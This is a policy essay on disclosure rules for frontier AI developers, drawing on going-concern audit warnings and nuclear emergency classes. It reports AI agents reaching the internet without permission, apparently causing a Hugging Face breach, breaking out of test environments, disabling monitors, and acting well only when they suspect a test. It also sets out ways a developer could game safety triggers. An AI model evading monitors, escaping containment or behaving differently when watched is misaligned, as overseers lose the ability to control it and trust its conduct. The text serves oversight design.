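Newer data give much the same picture. Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, in *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, collected 20,773 yearly observations of listed US companies from 2000 to 2014:

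| | Bankrupt within a year | Not bankrupt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor warned | 282 | 1,253 | 1,535 |
| Auditor did not warn | 240 | 18,998 | 19,238 |
| Total | 522 | 20,251 | 20,773 |

Auditors missed 240 of the 522 bankruptcies, or 46%. Of the companies they warned about, 82% did not go bankrupt within the year. Yet the warnings were very informative. A reader who knew nothing else about a company should have put its chance of bankruptcy at 2.5% before seeing the auditor's report, 18% after a warning, and 1.2% after a clean report.

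First-time warnings predict bankruptcy about as well. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated …* covers 2,921 first-time warnings from 1999 to 2015, and 16.8% of the companies entered bankruptcy within a year.

Some companies that did not go bankrupt after a warning found new money because the warning frightened them into looking for it, and others closed or sold themselves instead, so not all of these warnings were false alarms. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021), a review of 172 later papers, uses the customary term "errors" for both warnings without a bankruptcy and bankruptcies without a warning. But it points out that these aren't really errors, because auditors have to report doubt, not predict the future.

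Still, 18% is surprisingly low, given that people in a study cited by Mosco and Crowley took "substantial doubt" to mean a 50% to 70% chance of failure. Either auditors warned at a much lower chance of failure than that, or many companies saved themselves. Mosco and Crowley also report that some people read "probable", the word in the newer rule for managers, as more than 70%, and conclude that the new rule might lead to fewer warnings.

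### What a warning costs

Share prices usually fall when a warning appears. *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports* (Menon and Williams, 2010) found that prices fell further when the auditor cited trouble raising money or when the warning itself broke the terms of a loan. *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly* (Kausar, Taffler and Tan, 2009) found that the shares of warned US companies did about 14% worse than expected over the following year, so investors seem to have underreacted at first. It is hard to say how much of the initial fall the warning causes, because companies often publish it together with bad earnings, which would have pushed the price down anyway (Myers and colleagues, 2018).

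The company pays the auditor and can replace it. Geiger and colleagues cite research from 1998 showing that companies that survive a warning are significantly more likely to change auditors. It is harder to tell whether switching helps them, since a troubled company may get another warning from the new firm. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Lennox estimated what report each company in a British sample would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching. He concluded that companies did avoid unfavourable reports through this choice.

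Belgium limits clients' threats to leave their auditor by requiring companies to engage an audit firm for three years at a time. As *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* points out, the threat is more credible in the third year than in the first two. Auditors also have a reason to warn, because they often face lawsuits and a damaged reputation if they stay quiet and the company then fails.

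The Journal of Accountancy reports that some companies have preferred to issue no financial statements to outsiders rather than issue statements with a going-concern warning. Listed companies don't have this option.

### Does a warning cause the failure it predicts?

Managers have long argued that a going-concern warning is self-fulfilling because lenders withdraw credit or charge more, suppliers demand cash, customers leave, and a company that might have survived goes bankrupt. Some of these effects certainly occur. Papakostas and colleagues cite research showing that many loan contracts automatically raise the interest rate after a warning, and that the rating agency S&P tends to downgrade companies that receive one.

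It is hard to tell whether a going-concern warning contributes to a bankruptcy, because auditors warn about companies that are already in trouble, and they see confidential forecasts and contracts that researchers don't. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* reports that warned companies went bankrupt more often than distressed companies that received no warning. It treats this as confirmation that the warnings are self-fulfilling, but the result would be the same if the warnings had no effect and auditors used their private information to identify the companies most likely to fail.

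The ideal test would assign warnings at random, but nobody is going to do that. The next best would use something that makes auditors more likely to warn without affecting the company's prospects. Papakostas and colleagues doubt that such a thing exists, because companies choose their own auditors, so they calculated how large the effect of a warning would be under different assumptions about how much auditors privately know. If auditors know hardly anything beyond the public data, a warning raises the chance of bankruptcy by an average of 10 percentage points. If they know a moderate amount, the average is about 4 points, with an effect of 12 points for companies whose debts most exceeded their assets and about 3 points for the rest. Under the assumptions least favourable to a self-fulfilling prophecy, the average is 0.3 points.

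This is the most careful of these studies, and it makes some effect likely. But its method assumes that a warning can never save a company. A simpler statistical model implied that warnings had helped some firms, and the researchers dismissed this result as unreasonable. That dismissal seems too quick, because a frank warning can avert failure by forcing managers to cut costs or lenders to renegotiate.

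The belief that a going-concern warning can cause a company to fail affects behavior even if the warning's actual effect is small. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Going-concern judgments*, volunteers played auditors and clients. When a warning could itself cause the client to fail, the auditors gave fewer warnings and the clients switched auditors more often.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

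Silicon Valley Bank held deposits from technology start-ups. By the end of 2022 it had put $91 billion into bonds that it intended to keep until they matured. Interest rates had risen since it bought them, so the bonds would have sold for only $76 billion. Accounting rules allow a bank to value such bonds at roughly what it paid, so the $15 billion shortfall appeared in the notes to the accounts but did not reduce the bank's stated equity of about $16 billion.

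On February 24, 2023, KPMG signed a clean audit opinion for Silicon Valley Bank without a going-concern warning. On March 8, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more on March 10. Regulators closed the bank that day, two weeks after KPMG signed the opinion.

KPMG's critics can argue that the danger was obvious. The hidden loss nearly equalled the bank's equity, and federal insurance did not cover most of the deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first bad news. In KPMG's defence, the bank could pay its debts as long as depositors stayed, and in February few people would have called a run probable. US banks together had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their bonds, and nearly all of them survived. If auditors had warned about every bank in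 a similar position, most of the warnings would have been false alarms. Some might have started runs, since a warning can make a bank fail more easily than any other kind of company.

KPMG may therefore have applied the rule correctly, in which case the rule is at fault. Its test is whether failure is likely, but Silicon Valley Bank was fragile. It was sound until it came under stress, and then it failed within two days. The Federal Reserve's later review disclosed that its supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, which depositors did not know about because the findings were confidential.

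An AI developer can be fragile in the same way. Its filters, monitoring and account checks may work well until somebody steals a model's weights. All three then fail at once, because the thief runs the model on other computers. A developer that asks only whether its safeguards will probably hold could honestly give itself a clean report until the theft. It should also ask how high the risk would be if a theft succeeded.

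### Applying the rule to AI developers

The most useful thing to borrow is that managers must speak when they have serious doubt, without waiting to be certain. The level of doubt should be lower than in accounting, however. If p is the chance that the risk is over the limit, a rule that minimises expected harm requires a declaration when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)

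If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, developers should declare doubt at any probability above 10%. A threshold of 70% would make sense only if a missed warning did less than half as much harm as a false alarm. That weighting might be defensible for a struggling retail chain, but not for a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

The accounting rule's separate step for plans would also work well for AI developers. Companies often announce new safeguards, and readers struggle to tell which ones are running. Under the rule, a developer would first assess the risk with only the safeguards already in operation. It could then count planned safeguards only if it had approved them and they would probably work in time. OpenAI's framework allows work on a Critical model to resume with safeguards that have only been specified, but these would not count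 under the rule.

Accountants have a middle category for substantial doubt that a company's plans have removed, and the company must still disclose that doubt. For example, a company that saves itself by selling a warehouse has to tell investors that it was in trouble. A similar rule for AI developers would answer the argument that OpenAI's pause in August 2026 left it with nothing to declare. It would also have required Anthropic to disclose the gap in its biological-weapons filters, even after repairing it, if the gap had raised substantial doubt.

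Assessing risk over a fixed period would force developers to look ahead. Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed the models it had on July 15, while a company's managers have to consider debts that haven't yet fallen due. A year is too long for AI, since nobody can say much about models that don't exist yet. Six months would match the longest gap Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. Developers would also have to reassess whenever they trained a much stronger model or a major safeguard failed.

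The second signature is worth copying, but with more protection for the assessor's independence. Outside assessors of AI developers depend on the company for access, much as auditors depend on their clients for fees, and the research on switching suggests that such dependence matters. Fixed terms like Belgium's would help, especially if they were longer than three years or could not be renewed, so that the assessor would not need to please the client in the final year to be reappointed.

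The ban on conditional wording would be awkward for everyone. Anthropic, for example, could not have concluded in August that, if it followed its safeguards, no pause was necessary. It would have had to state whether it was following them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An auditor can ask the bank how much money a company has, and the company's debts have amounts and due dates that it can't change on its own. AI developers, by contrast, have no common unit of risk and set their own limits. A strict duty to declare might even encourage them to publish vaguer limits or none, like the firms that would rather issue no accounts. The duty would work only if the law also required each developer to publish a limit and to announce any change before relying on it.

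Auditors can also learn from failures, since the data of Papakostas and colleagues alone include 522 bankruptcies. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, and a few years without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that twelve developers each assessed their risk twice a year for five years, and no catastrophe happened. After those 120 assessments, the chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as about 2.5% per assessment (3 ÷ 120, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 24 assessments a year, that would mean a catastrophe about every 20 months. Smaller events, such as models escaping from tests, happen often enough to count, but nobody knows how many of them correspond to one catastrophe.

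The two kinds of warning also differ in who is at risk. A going-concern warning works largely because its readers can protect themselves. Investors can sell their shares, and suppliers can ask for cash in advance. Both also agreed to do business with the company. Someone who lives in a city that a model might help to attack has no similar way to protect themselves and may never have used the model. Publishing the doubt does little for that person unless someone with authority acts on it.

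A warning is less likely to be self-fulfilling in AI than in company finance, which favours making a declaration. A going-concern warning can drive away the money that would have kept the company solvent. Announcing that a model is unsafe doesn't generally make it less safe, and losing customers may reduce the risk by reducing use. But the announcement could reveal to attackers which safeguard is weak, so a developer should be able to keep technical details out of the public version. A developer that loses too much revenue might also be unable to pay for the security and monitoring it still needs.

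### A doubt test for AI

A version of the substantial-doubt test for frontier developers might read as follows:

A developer must declare substantial doubt about a named catastrophic risk if it cannot show that the safeguards now in operation will keep the risk within its published limit for the next six months. It must judge this by its published standard, using the evidence it has or could reasonably obtain. It may treat planned safeguards as removing the doubt only if it has approved and funded them and can show that they will probably work before the risk exceeds the limit. Even then, it must disclose both the doubt and the plans. An outside assessor must state separately, in every period, whether it agrees.

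The wording "cannot show" applies the evidence standard, whereas the accounting rule requires managers to warn only if they think failure is probable.

In August 2026, the draft would have required OpenAI to disclose substantial doubt about the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. OpenAI could have added that the pause removed the doubt for the work it had stopped. To say the same about the training that continued, it would have needed evidence that the new controls were already working.

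It is harder to say whether Anthropic's August report would have passed the draft test. It might well have, because the company rated the risk as low and METR later agreed about the models of July 15. But both assessments covered models that already existed. To pass, Anthropic would have had to make its case for everything it expected to train or use until mid-February 2027, and METR would have had to sign a view on that too.

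The draft would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, because none of OpenAI's published limits clearly covered it.

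## Nuclear emergency classes and triggers set in advance

Operators of an American nuclear plant decide whether to declare an emergency by comparing their instrument readings with a table that the regulator approved long before. If a reading is past its limit, they declare an emergency without having to work out how likely a catastrophe is. Much of the table concerns the state of particular barriers, so it works even when nobody can estimate the total risk. A similar table for AI developers might have caught the Hugging Face breach.

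### The four classes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) won't license a new power reactor unless it is reasonably sure that the plant and the local authorities can protect people in a radiological emergency. Its rule *Emergency plans*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires plants to use a standard scheme of emergency classes. The four classes are unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency.

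The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, supplied most of the detail in *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), which the NRC endorsed. The scheme relies heavily on counting barriers between a reactor's radioactive material and the outside world. The three barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed system that holds the cooling water, and the containment building.

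| Class | State of the plant | Barriers | Release of radioactive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining | None need be in danger yet | More than twice the plant's permitted limits for an hour |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may have | Cladding or cooling system lost or in danger | Dose beyond the site above 10 millirem |
| Site area emergency | Major failure of equipment that protects the public, actual or likely | Any two lost or in danger | Dose above 100 millirem |
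| General emergency | Serious core damage under way or imminent, and containment may fail | Two lost, and the third lost or in danger | Dose above 1,000 millirem |

A plant declares an alert at 10 millirem, roughly the dose from a chest X-ray, and a site area emergency at 100 millirem. These are 1% and 10% of the level at which federal guidelines call for protecting the public. An alert is meant to make sure that emergency staff are available, and a site area emergency is meant to put the people who would run an evacuation at their posts. *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, a page by Louisiana's emergency agency (GOHSEP), advises residents that they need not do anything during an unusual event or an alert.

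A general emergency sets off protective actions that planners have worked out beforehand: evacuation, sheltering indoors and sometimes potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. The plans generally cover people within about 10 miles of the plant, and food and water within about 50. Plant operators also estimate how long an evacuation would take, and must redo the estimate if population growth adds 30 minutes or 25% to it, whichever is less.

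### From a meter to a declaration

The NRC describes emergency action levels as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" for the four emergency classes. Under *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant must agree on its initial action levels with state and local authorities and get the NRC's approval. It must review them with those authorities every year, and it can't replace the whole scheme until the NRC approves the new one.

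Suppose a plant has a radiation monitor in its ventilation stack. Its engineers calculate in advance that, in typical weather, each unit on the monitor corresponds to a dose of 0.02 millirem over an hour for a person at the site boundary. The alert level of 10 millirem then corresponds to a reading of 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 units. A site area emergency corresponds to 5,000 units and a general emergency to 50,000. The engineers put these figures in the table so nobody in the control room has to do the calculation under stress.

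At 14:00, the reading passes 500 and keeps rising. The operators compare it with a second instrument to rule out a fault. The action level requires the reading to stay above 500 for 15 minutes, but the person in charge should not wait that long if it is clear that the reading will stay above 500. The plant also has 15 minutes to classify an emergency, and the two periods run at the same time, so it must declare an alert by about 14:15.

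It then has 15 minutes, until 14:30, to notify state and local authorities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires it to notify the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration (15:15). By then it must also have switched on a data link that sends plant readings to the NRC. If technicians use the actual wind to calculate a dose of only 6 millirem at 14:40, that result replaces the figure in the table, and the plant can end the alert if no other trigger applies.

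Plants often declare emergencies about this quickly. The Brunswick plant in North Carolina lost its outside power supply at about 23:02 on August 3, 2020, and declared an unusual event at 23:12. Its backup generators had started as designed. At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, a smoke alarm went off at about 12:38 one day in May 2020, and the plant made its declaration at 12:53.

The deadline is short because, as an NRC training manual explains, people outside the plant may have to act at once. Appendix E also forbids plants to use the 15 minutes as a "grace period" for fixing the problem to avoid declaring an emergency. The industry guidance repeats this, but adds that a plant need not declare an emergency if an operator happens to fix a fast-moving problem before the declaration is complete. For example, a backup water pump might fail to start automatically and an operator might start it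 by hand within a minute. The exception is sensible, but an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a manager had stalled the declaration to give the operator time.

The scheme leaves some room for judgement, mainly to allow more caution. The person in charge may declare a class if the situation fits its definition, even when no listed trigger has been met, and should declare one if a trigger is about to be met. During an emergency, the plant must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". A similar rule would require AI developers to report a good deal, because they don't understand much of their models' behavior.

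### How often plants declare

In 2013, American nuclear plants declared 29 unusual events, three alerts and nothing more serious, according to *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, a post by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The latest site area emergency it lists occurred in February 2006 at LaSalle in Illinois, where workers could not at first verify that three control rods had gone fully into the reactor after an automatic shutdown. No American plant has declared a general emergency since 1979.

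The number of declarations has since fallen. Operations Support Services' *2020 U.S. Nuclear Power Industry Emergency Classification Notifications* (2021) lists nine unusual events and no alerts in 2020, compared with a benchmark of about 33 declarations a year. Three of the nine remain after excluding two from small non-power reactors, two that plants later retracted, and two that probably would not have required a declaration if the plants had adopted the 2012 guidance.

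The consultancy attributes the decline to the 2012 guidance and expects the guidance to keep reducing declarations. The decline may well reflect fewer false alarms, but it could also mean that the industry, which writes its own triggers, has gradually made them harder to meet. The yearly count fits either explanation, and the consultancy isn't neutral, since its own Kelly Walker helped write the guidance. However, the NRC has to endorse each revision, and some of the work is done in public. In June 2026, for example, Young raised a query on the industry's behalf about a single trigger, for a reactor that fails to shut down (*Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, 2026).

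False alarms in the lowest class cause little disruption. In October 2020, the Monticello plant in Minnesota declared an unusual event because a helicopter had hovered over it for about ten minutes. The helicopter turned out to be inspecting power lines for another utility. The plant ended the event within six hours, ran at full power throughout, and later retracted the notice. Even an alert need not disrupt much. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *History of U.S. Nuclear Plants Responding to Extreme Natural Events* records that the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey was on alert for almost 48 hours during Superstorm Sandy in 2012 because of high water at its cooling intake.

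An unnecessary evacuation would be far worse, because evacuations kill people. At Fukushima, around 60 hospital and care-home patients died during the evacuation or soon after it. This difference in harm is the best argument for having several classes, because a plant with only one would have to choose between frequent false alarms and declaring too late. The formula used above for going-concern doubt gives each class its own threshold. If missing an unusual event does 199 times as much harm as declaring one needlessly, plants should declare at any probability above 1 ÷ 200 = 0.5%. If the ratio for a general emergency is only nine, the threshold is 10%, as before.

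Plants sometimes discover that a trigger was met only after the condition has passed. They must then report it to the NRC within an hour of the discovery, but the guidance does not ask them to declare an emergency. NRC inspectors can treat a late or wrong classification as a violation, and they treat it more severely for more serious emergencies. The agency also tracks, mostly through drills, how often each plant classifies emergencies and notifies the authorities correctly and on time. A plant that scores below 90% over two years gets closer inspection. This score is useful because it measures whether staff would declare an emergency without waiting for a real one.

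### Three Mile Island, 1979

The present scheme came out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water for hours before the plant declared an emergency. At about 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped in Unit 2. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let water drain out. The operators thought the valve had closed because its indicator light went off, but the light showed only that the signal holding the valve open had stopped. Other readings misled them into thinking the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

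The plant already had a plan with its own emergency classes. Staff declared a site emergency at about 6:56, after radiation alarms had gone off in several places, and called the state about six minutes later. At about 7:20, the reading on a monitor in the dome of the containment building reached the level at which the plan required a general emergency. The station manager declared one at 7:24.

The operators had spent nearly three hours interpreting confusing instruments without declaring an emergency. Once a reading met a trigger, the manager declared one in about four minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the trigger's effect, because by 7:20 everyone knew that something was badly wrong. But the operators had delayed mainly because they already had an explanation for what they saw and fitted new readings into it. Dishonesty had little to do with it. Later schemes included triggers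 for the loss of water, so operators no longer have to understand an accident before they declare an emergency.

The plant called the NRC's regional office shortly after 7:00 and reached an answering service. Staff picked up the message when the office opened at 7:45. The NRC began to reconsider emergency planning that June. In February 1980, it required plants to telephone its operations centre within an hour of a significant event (NRC, 1980). It now lists round-the-clock staffing of that centre among the main safety improvements in its history.

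There was also a serious false alarm two days after the accident began. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the plant. NRC officials in Washington had just calculated that a release might produce the same dose rate at ground level, so they took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. The governor eventually advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, far more than he had advised to go. A preset action level would have specified where to take the reading.

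### Fukushima, 2011

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the operator, TEPCO, quickly gave the formal warnings. An earthquake struck at 14:46 on March 11, 2011, and the tsunami that flooded the plant arrived about 50 minutes later. At 15:42, TEPCO notified the authorities that it had lost all AC power, which was a trigger under Japan's nuclear emergency law. At 16:36, it concluded that a more serious trigger applied, because it could no longer read the water level in two reactors or confirm that cooling water was reaching them. It reported this at 16:45.

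TEPCO's report was a pure case of the evidence standard, because TEPCO reported an emergency when it couldn't confirm that cooling was working, without knowing that cooling had failed. The fuel in Unit 1 was in fact already close to melting. The next steps were slower, with the government declaring a nuclear emergency at 19:03 and the prefecture issuing the first evacuation order at 20:50.

TEPCO was much less frank about the state of the reactors. It spoke of "core damage" for two months and did not acknowledge meltdowns until May. In 2016, it disclosed that its manual at the time of the accident had defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core. By March 14, three days into the accident, its readings indicated damage well above that level in two reactors. A panel that TEPCO commissioned found that the company's president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

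The company thus had one trigger in law and another in an internal manual. It acted on the legal trigger within minutes, even in the chaos after the tsunami, but ignored the other for two months. The two cases differed in many other ways, including the level of public attention, but TEPCO probably could not have ignored the manual's 5% definition for so long if it had been public and regulators had been watching the same readings.

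### Severity ratings and warnings to neighbours

The Fukushima rating that most people heard about came from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which officials use to explain to the public how bad an event was. It is not an emergency class. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each step is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Japan's regulator provisionally rated Fukushima 4 on March 12, then raised the rating to 5 on March 18 and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, on April 12.

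Some people took the changes as evidence of a cover-up, and the early ratings were too low. But people near the plant should not have been waiting for an INES rating, because it depends largely on how much radioactive material got out, which takes weeks to establish. An emergency class depends on what may happen next, so a plant can be right to declare a general emergency even if it then releases almost no radioactive material. Like INES ratings, AI developers' incident reports describe what has already happened, so even a good severity scale for AI incidents would not replace a scale for warnings.

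Countries also had to learn to warn each other. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries for more than two days. Workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination on the morning of April 28 and at first suspected their own reactor. Moscow made a short announcement that evening.

Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state that has joined must notify other states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and the state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and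 any protective measures.

The convention was a real improvement on having no duty, and governments agreed on it very quickly. But it has no equivalent of the action levels. It sets no radiation level and no deadline in hours, and the state where the accident happened decides whether the release could matter to anyone else. A government that wanted to wait could probably find a reason to. AI safety frameworks have much the same weakness when they commit developers to reporting "significant" risks.

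### A draft scale for AI developers

A frontier developer also has three barriers, although they are less solid than a reactor's. Training makes a model unwilling to do harm or go beyond its instructions. Supervision (filters, monitors and account checks) catches what training misses. Containment (isolated test environments and security for the weights) keeps the model on computers the developer can switch off.

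The scale below counts failures of these barriers. Its figures are placeholders, and any one trigger is enough.

| Class | Meaning | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A safeguard has slipped, but the barriers hold | A required filter or monitor was off for more than 24 hours; or a model used a network or account without authorisation |
| Alert | One barrier has failed | A model broke out of its test environment or disabled a monitor; or testers got more than 5% of a fixed set of dangerous requests past all the filters; or a model failed a published behaviour test and staff still use it with access to company systems |
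| Control emergency | The developer cannot show that the risk is within its limit | Two barriers have failed, or the developer cannot show that they work, for the same model; or the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached its highest danger threshold, and copies are running without the safeguards for that threshold; or an alert has lasted 14 days |
| General emergency | Catastrophic harm outside the company is possible, and the developer cannot prevent it by itself | An outsider has the weights of a model at the highest threshold; or such a model is running on computers that the developer cannot switch off |

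The developer must make the declaration when it reaches the third class, at which point it would also fail the doubt test in the previous section. The two lower classes give outsiders some warning and let the company practice admitting to problems while the consequences of doing so are still small. Theft of a model triggers the highest class immediately because it defeats all three barriers at once.

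In late May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, the company would have had to give notice. When it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own models on July 20, it would have had to declare a control emergency, since containment had failed and nobody had been running the usual monitors. The nuclear guidance exempts planned work that meets a trigger only if the work goes as planned and stays within the plant's licence, so OpenAI could not have avoided a declaration merely by saying that it had reduced the safeguards on purpose for a test.

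OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra on August 7 would have been another control emergency, though OpenAI could have downgraded it after showing that every remaining copy ran under the stricter controls. The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would have required a notice. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withheld in September, would have required an alert only if staff kept using it with access to company systems.

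These results seem about right, but they are weak evidence that the scale would catch the next accident, because anyone can write triggers that catch past accidents.

### Unreliable instruments

AI has no full equivalent of a radiation monitor, but several of the triggers don't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is. Ordinary computer logs can record whether a filter was running, whether a model opened an outside connection and where copies of the weights are stored, if the developer keeps the logs and protects them from the model.

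Testing filters is harder, and small tests are noisy. Suppose the true share of dangerous requests that get through is 4%, below the 5% trigger. In a test with 200 requests, chance alone would push the result above 5% about 18% of the time. With 2,000 requests, that falls to about 1%. Extra requests are inexpensive to run, so a developer has little excuse for using a test that is too small.

The objection is stronger when applied to the meaning of the 5% figure. Nuclear engineers can calculate roughly what dose a stack reading will produce, but nobody can calculate how much a filter that lets through 5% of requests raises the chance of a biological attack. The figure would be a convention, and a developer and its assessor might have to revise it as they learned more. It could still force a company to make an announcement at a definite moment, but listeners would learn less from the emergency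 class than people living near a reactor do.

Instruments can also stop working. Plants must report within eight hours a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency, such as losing a large part of the control room's displays, even if nothing else is wrong. The draft scale copies this by treating a monitor that is off as an event and a barrier the developer can't check as failed.

### Models that suspect a test

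By late 2026, developers and government testers had repeatedly found that frontier models suspected they were being tested, and in some evaluations a model considered the possibility almost every time. Good behaviour in such a test may be no more reliable a signal than the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which worked correctly but did not show whether the valve was closed.

The operators at Three Mile Island had better evidence, since the pipe behind the valve was unusually hot, but they explained it away. An AI developer can get equivalent evidence by checking a random sample of what its models did on real tasks, where they have less reason to suspect a test, for actions that went beyond their instructions. It can also rely more on supervision and containment, because whether they are working depends less on the model's good faith.

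This doesn't fully solve the problem. Ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so a clean record there is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had one. A very capable model might also look harmless to the monitors. On the strictest reading of the scale, a developer whose behaviour tests had lost their value could not show that training works, and would be a single failure away from a control emergency for as long as it ran the model. That is uncomfortable, but it describes the position of a company relying on two barriers. If this alone put every developer on permanent alert, people would soon stop paying attention, so the alert class requires an observed failure.

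### Managing to the threshold

Any fixed trigger gives people an incentive to stay just short of it. A release at twice a nuclear plant's limits for 60 minutes counts as an unusual event. A release at four times the limits for 30 minutes emits the same amount but doesn't meet the trigger, because the guidance forbids averaging. An AI developer could likewise avoid a trigger by restarting a monitor after 23 hours, or by training a model on the requests used in the filter test.

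It could also test until it gets a result it likes. Suppose that 8% of dangerous requests really do get past the filters. A single test with 200 requests would come out at 5% or lower about 7% of the time. If the company ran ten such tests and counted only the best, it would have a better than even chance of passing:

1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.52

Developers should therefore have to register each test before running it and count every result. An outside assessor should hold a separate set of requests that the company never sees. Officers should be free to declare a higher class than the triggers require, but never a lower one. Someone should also add up repeated near misses, so that five 23-hour outages in a month are not ignored.

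Nuclear plants face the same temptation, and the NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site who can see the instruments. The NRC also limits changes to the triggers. A plant may change a single trigger without the NRC's approval only if it concludes that the change would not make its emergency plan less effective. Otherwise it must keep using the old trigger until the NRC approves the change. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times within about three months of adopting version 3.0, and needed no outside body's permission. Some of those changes were improvements, and a young field has to correct its mistakes quickly. A reasonable compromise would let a developer tighten a trigger at once, but make it wait for an outside assessor's published opinion before loosening one.

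## What the declaration should say

A developer that meets a trigger still has to write the declaration, and a fixed list of contents would leave it less room to downplay the news. Each item should let some reader do something they otherwise couldn't. Anything else can wait for a longer report.

### The contents

The declaration should open with one plain sentence saying either that the company can no longer keep a named risk within its limit or that it can no longer show that it is doing so. The company must choose one, so that an official who reads nothing else will know what has happened.

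The company should name the risk and every model involved, including those that only its own staff use. Customers can then check whether they depend on one of these models. A vaguer phrase, such as "our most advanced systems", would let the company decide later which models it meant.

The declaration should quote the limit word for word and give the version and date of the safety framework. Readers can then compare the limit with the evidence, and they will notice if the company later rewrites the limit.

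The evidence should cover what the company tested, how often, what happened and the result's margin of error. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers who review new attacks on encryption, asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. The same request makes sense for safeguards, because three successful attacks on a filter are alarming in ten attempts but much less so in 10,000.

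Readers also need to know whether the problem is getting worse. If a filter lets through a steady 1% of dangerous requests, a regulator has time to send its own experts. If the figure doubles every month, it will reach 8% in three months, and the regulator may have to act on the company's numbers.

A company will prefer to talk about what it has stopped, but the declaration should also cover what is still running, because the remaining danger comes from that. It should state how many people are using the model, for what purpose, and whether the model can reach the internet.

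The company should then ask for the help it needs. It might ask a cloud provider to isolate some computers, or ask other developers to look for the same flaw. If it asks for nothing, it implies that it can fix the problem alone, and readers can ask why it hasn't.

A declaration should state how many of the people who reviewed the finding disagreed with it or with the response, and what they wanted instead, so that a regulator knows there is another view to ask about. Dissent within the firm rarely reaches the public. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separate internal reviewers criticise each draft Risk Report. Their comments go to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic doesn't promise to publish them. Naming reviewers in the declaration could make them more timid, so the company should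 do so only with their consent.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety framework should sign. This tells a legislator or a court whom to question.

### Updates and withdrawal

The declaration should give the date and time of the next update, even if the company expects to have no news by then. Vague promises of news can do harm. In late November 2026, CIRG put up a website listing 21 cryptographers, with a link to a "forthcoming statement". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes how people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe.

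An update every three days might suit a control emergency, the class at which the draft scale requires a declaration. The company should also publish an update immediately if another barrier fails, if it wants to restart work it had stopped, or if a figure in the declaration turns out to be wrong. Anthropic generally reports departures from its stated safeguards in the next Risk Report, which is too slow for this purpose.

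Last, the original declaration should state the condition for withdrawing it, so that the company can't pick an easier test later. An outside assessor should confirm that the condition has been met. Loosening the limit should never satisfy it, but deleting the model could if no other copy exists and the company doesn't have a similar model with the same problem.

A company should also make clear whether it is withdrawing a declaration because a real danger has passed or correcting one that was mistaken. Frequent corrections suggest that the company measures its risk poorly, while frequent withdrawals suggest that it keeps getting into real trouble. It should keep both kinds of notice online beside the original declaration.

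### Comparison with existing reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers regularly send safety information to governments, each other and independent experts. The proposal could build on an executive order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to report test results to the US government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and the European Union have since made some reporting compulsory, but neither has adopted the whole proposal.

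| Item | Anthropic's Risk Report, under version 3.0 | Reporting list by Kolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence that control is lost or unproven | Only an acknowledgement of "significant" absolute risk | Not on the list |
| Risk and models | Yes, with some internal models | Yes, with current and upcoming training runs |
| Limit exceeded | Partly: whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards meet the recommended standard | Not on the list |
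| Evidence and uncertainty | Evidence, with no set way to express uncertainty | Test results, accidents and near misses |
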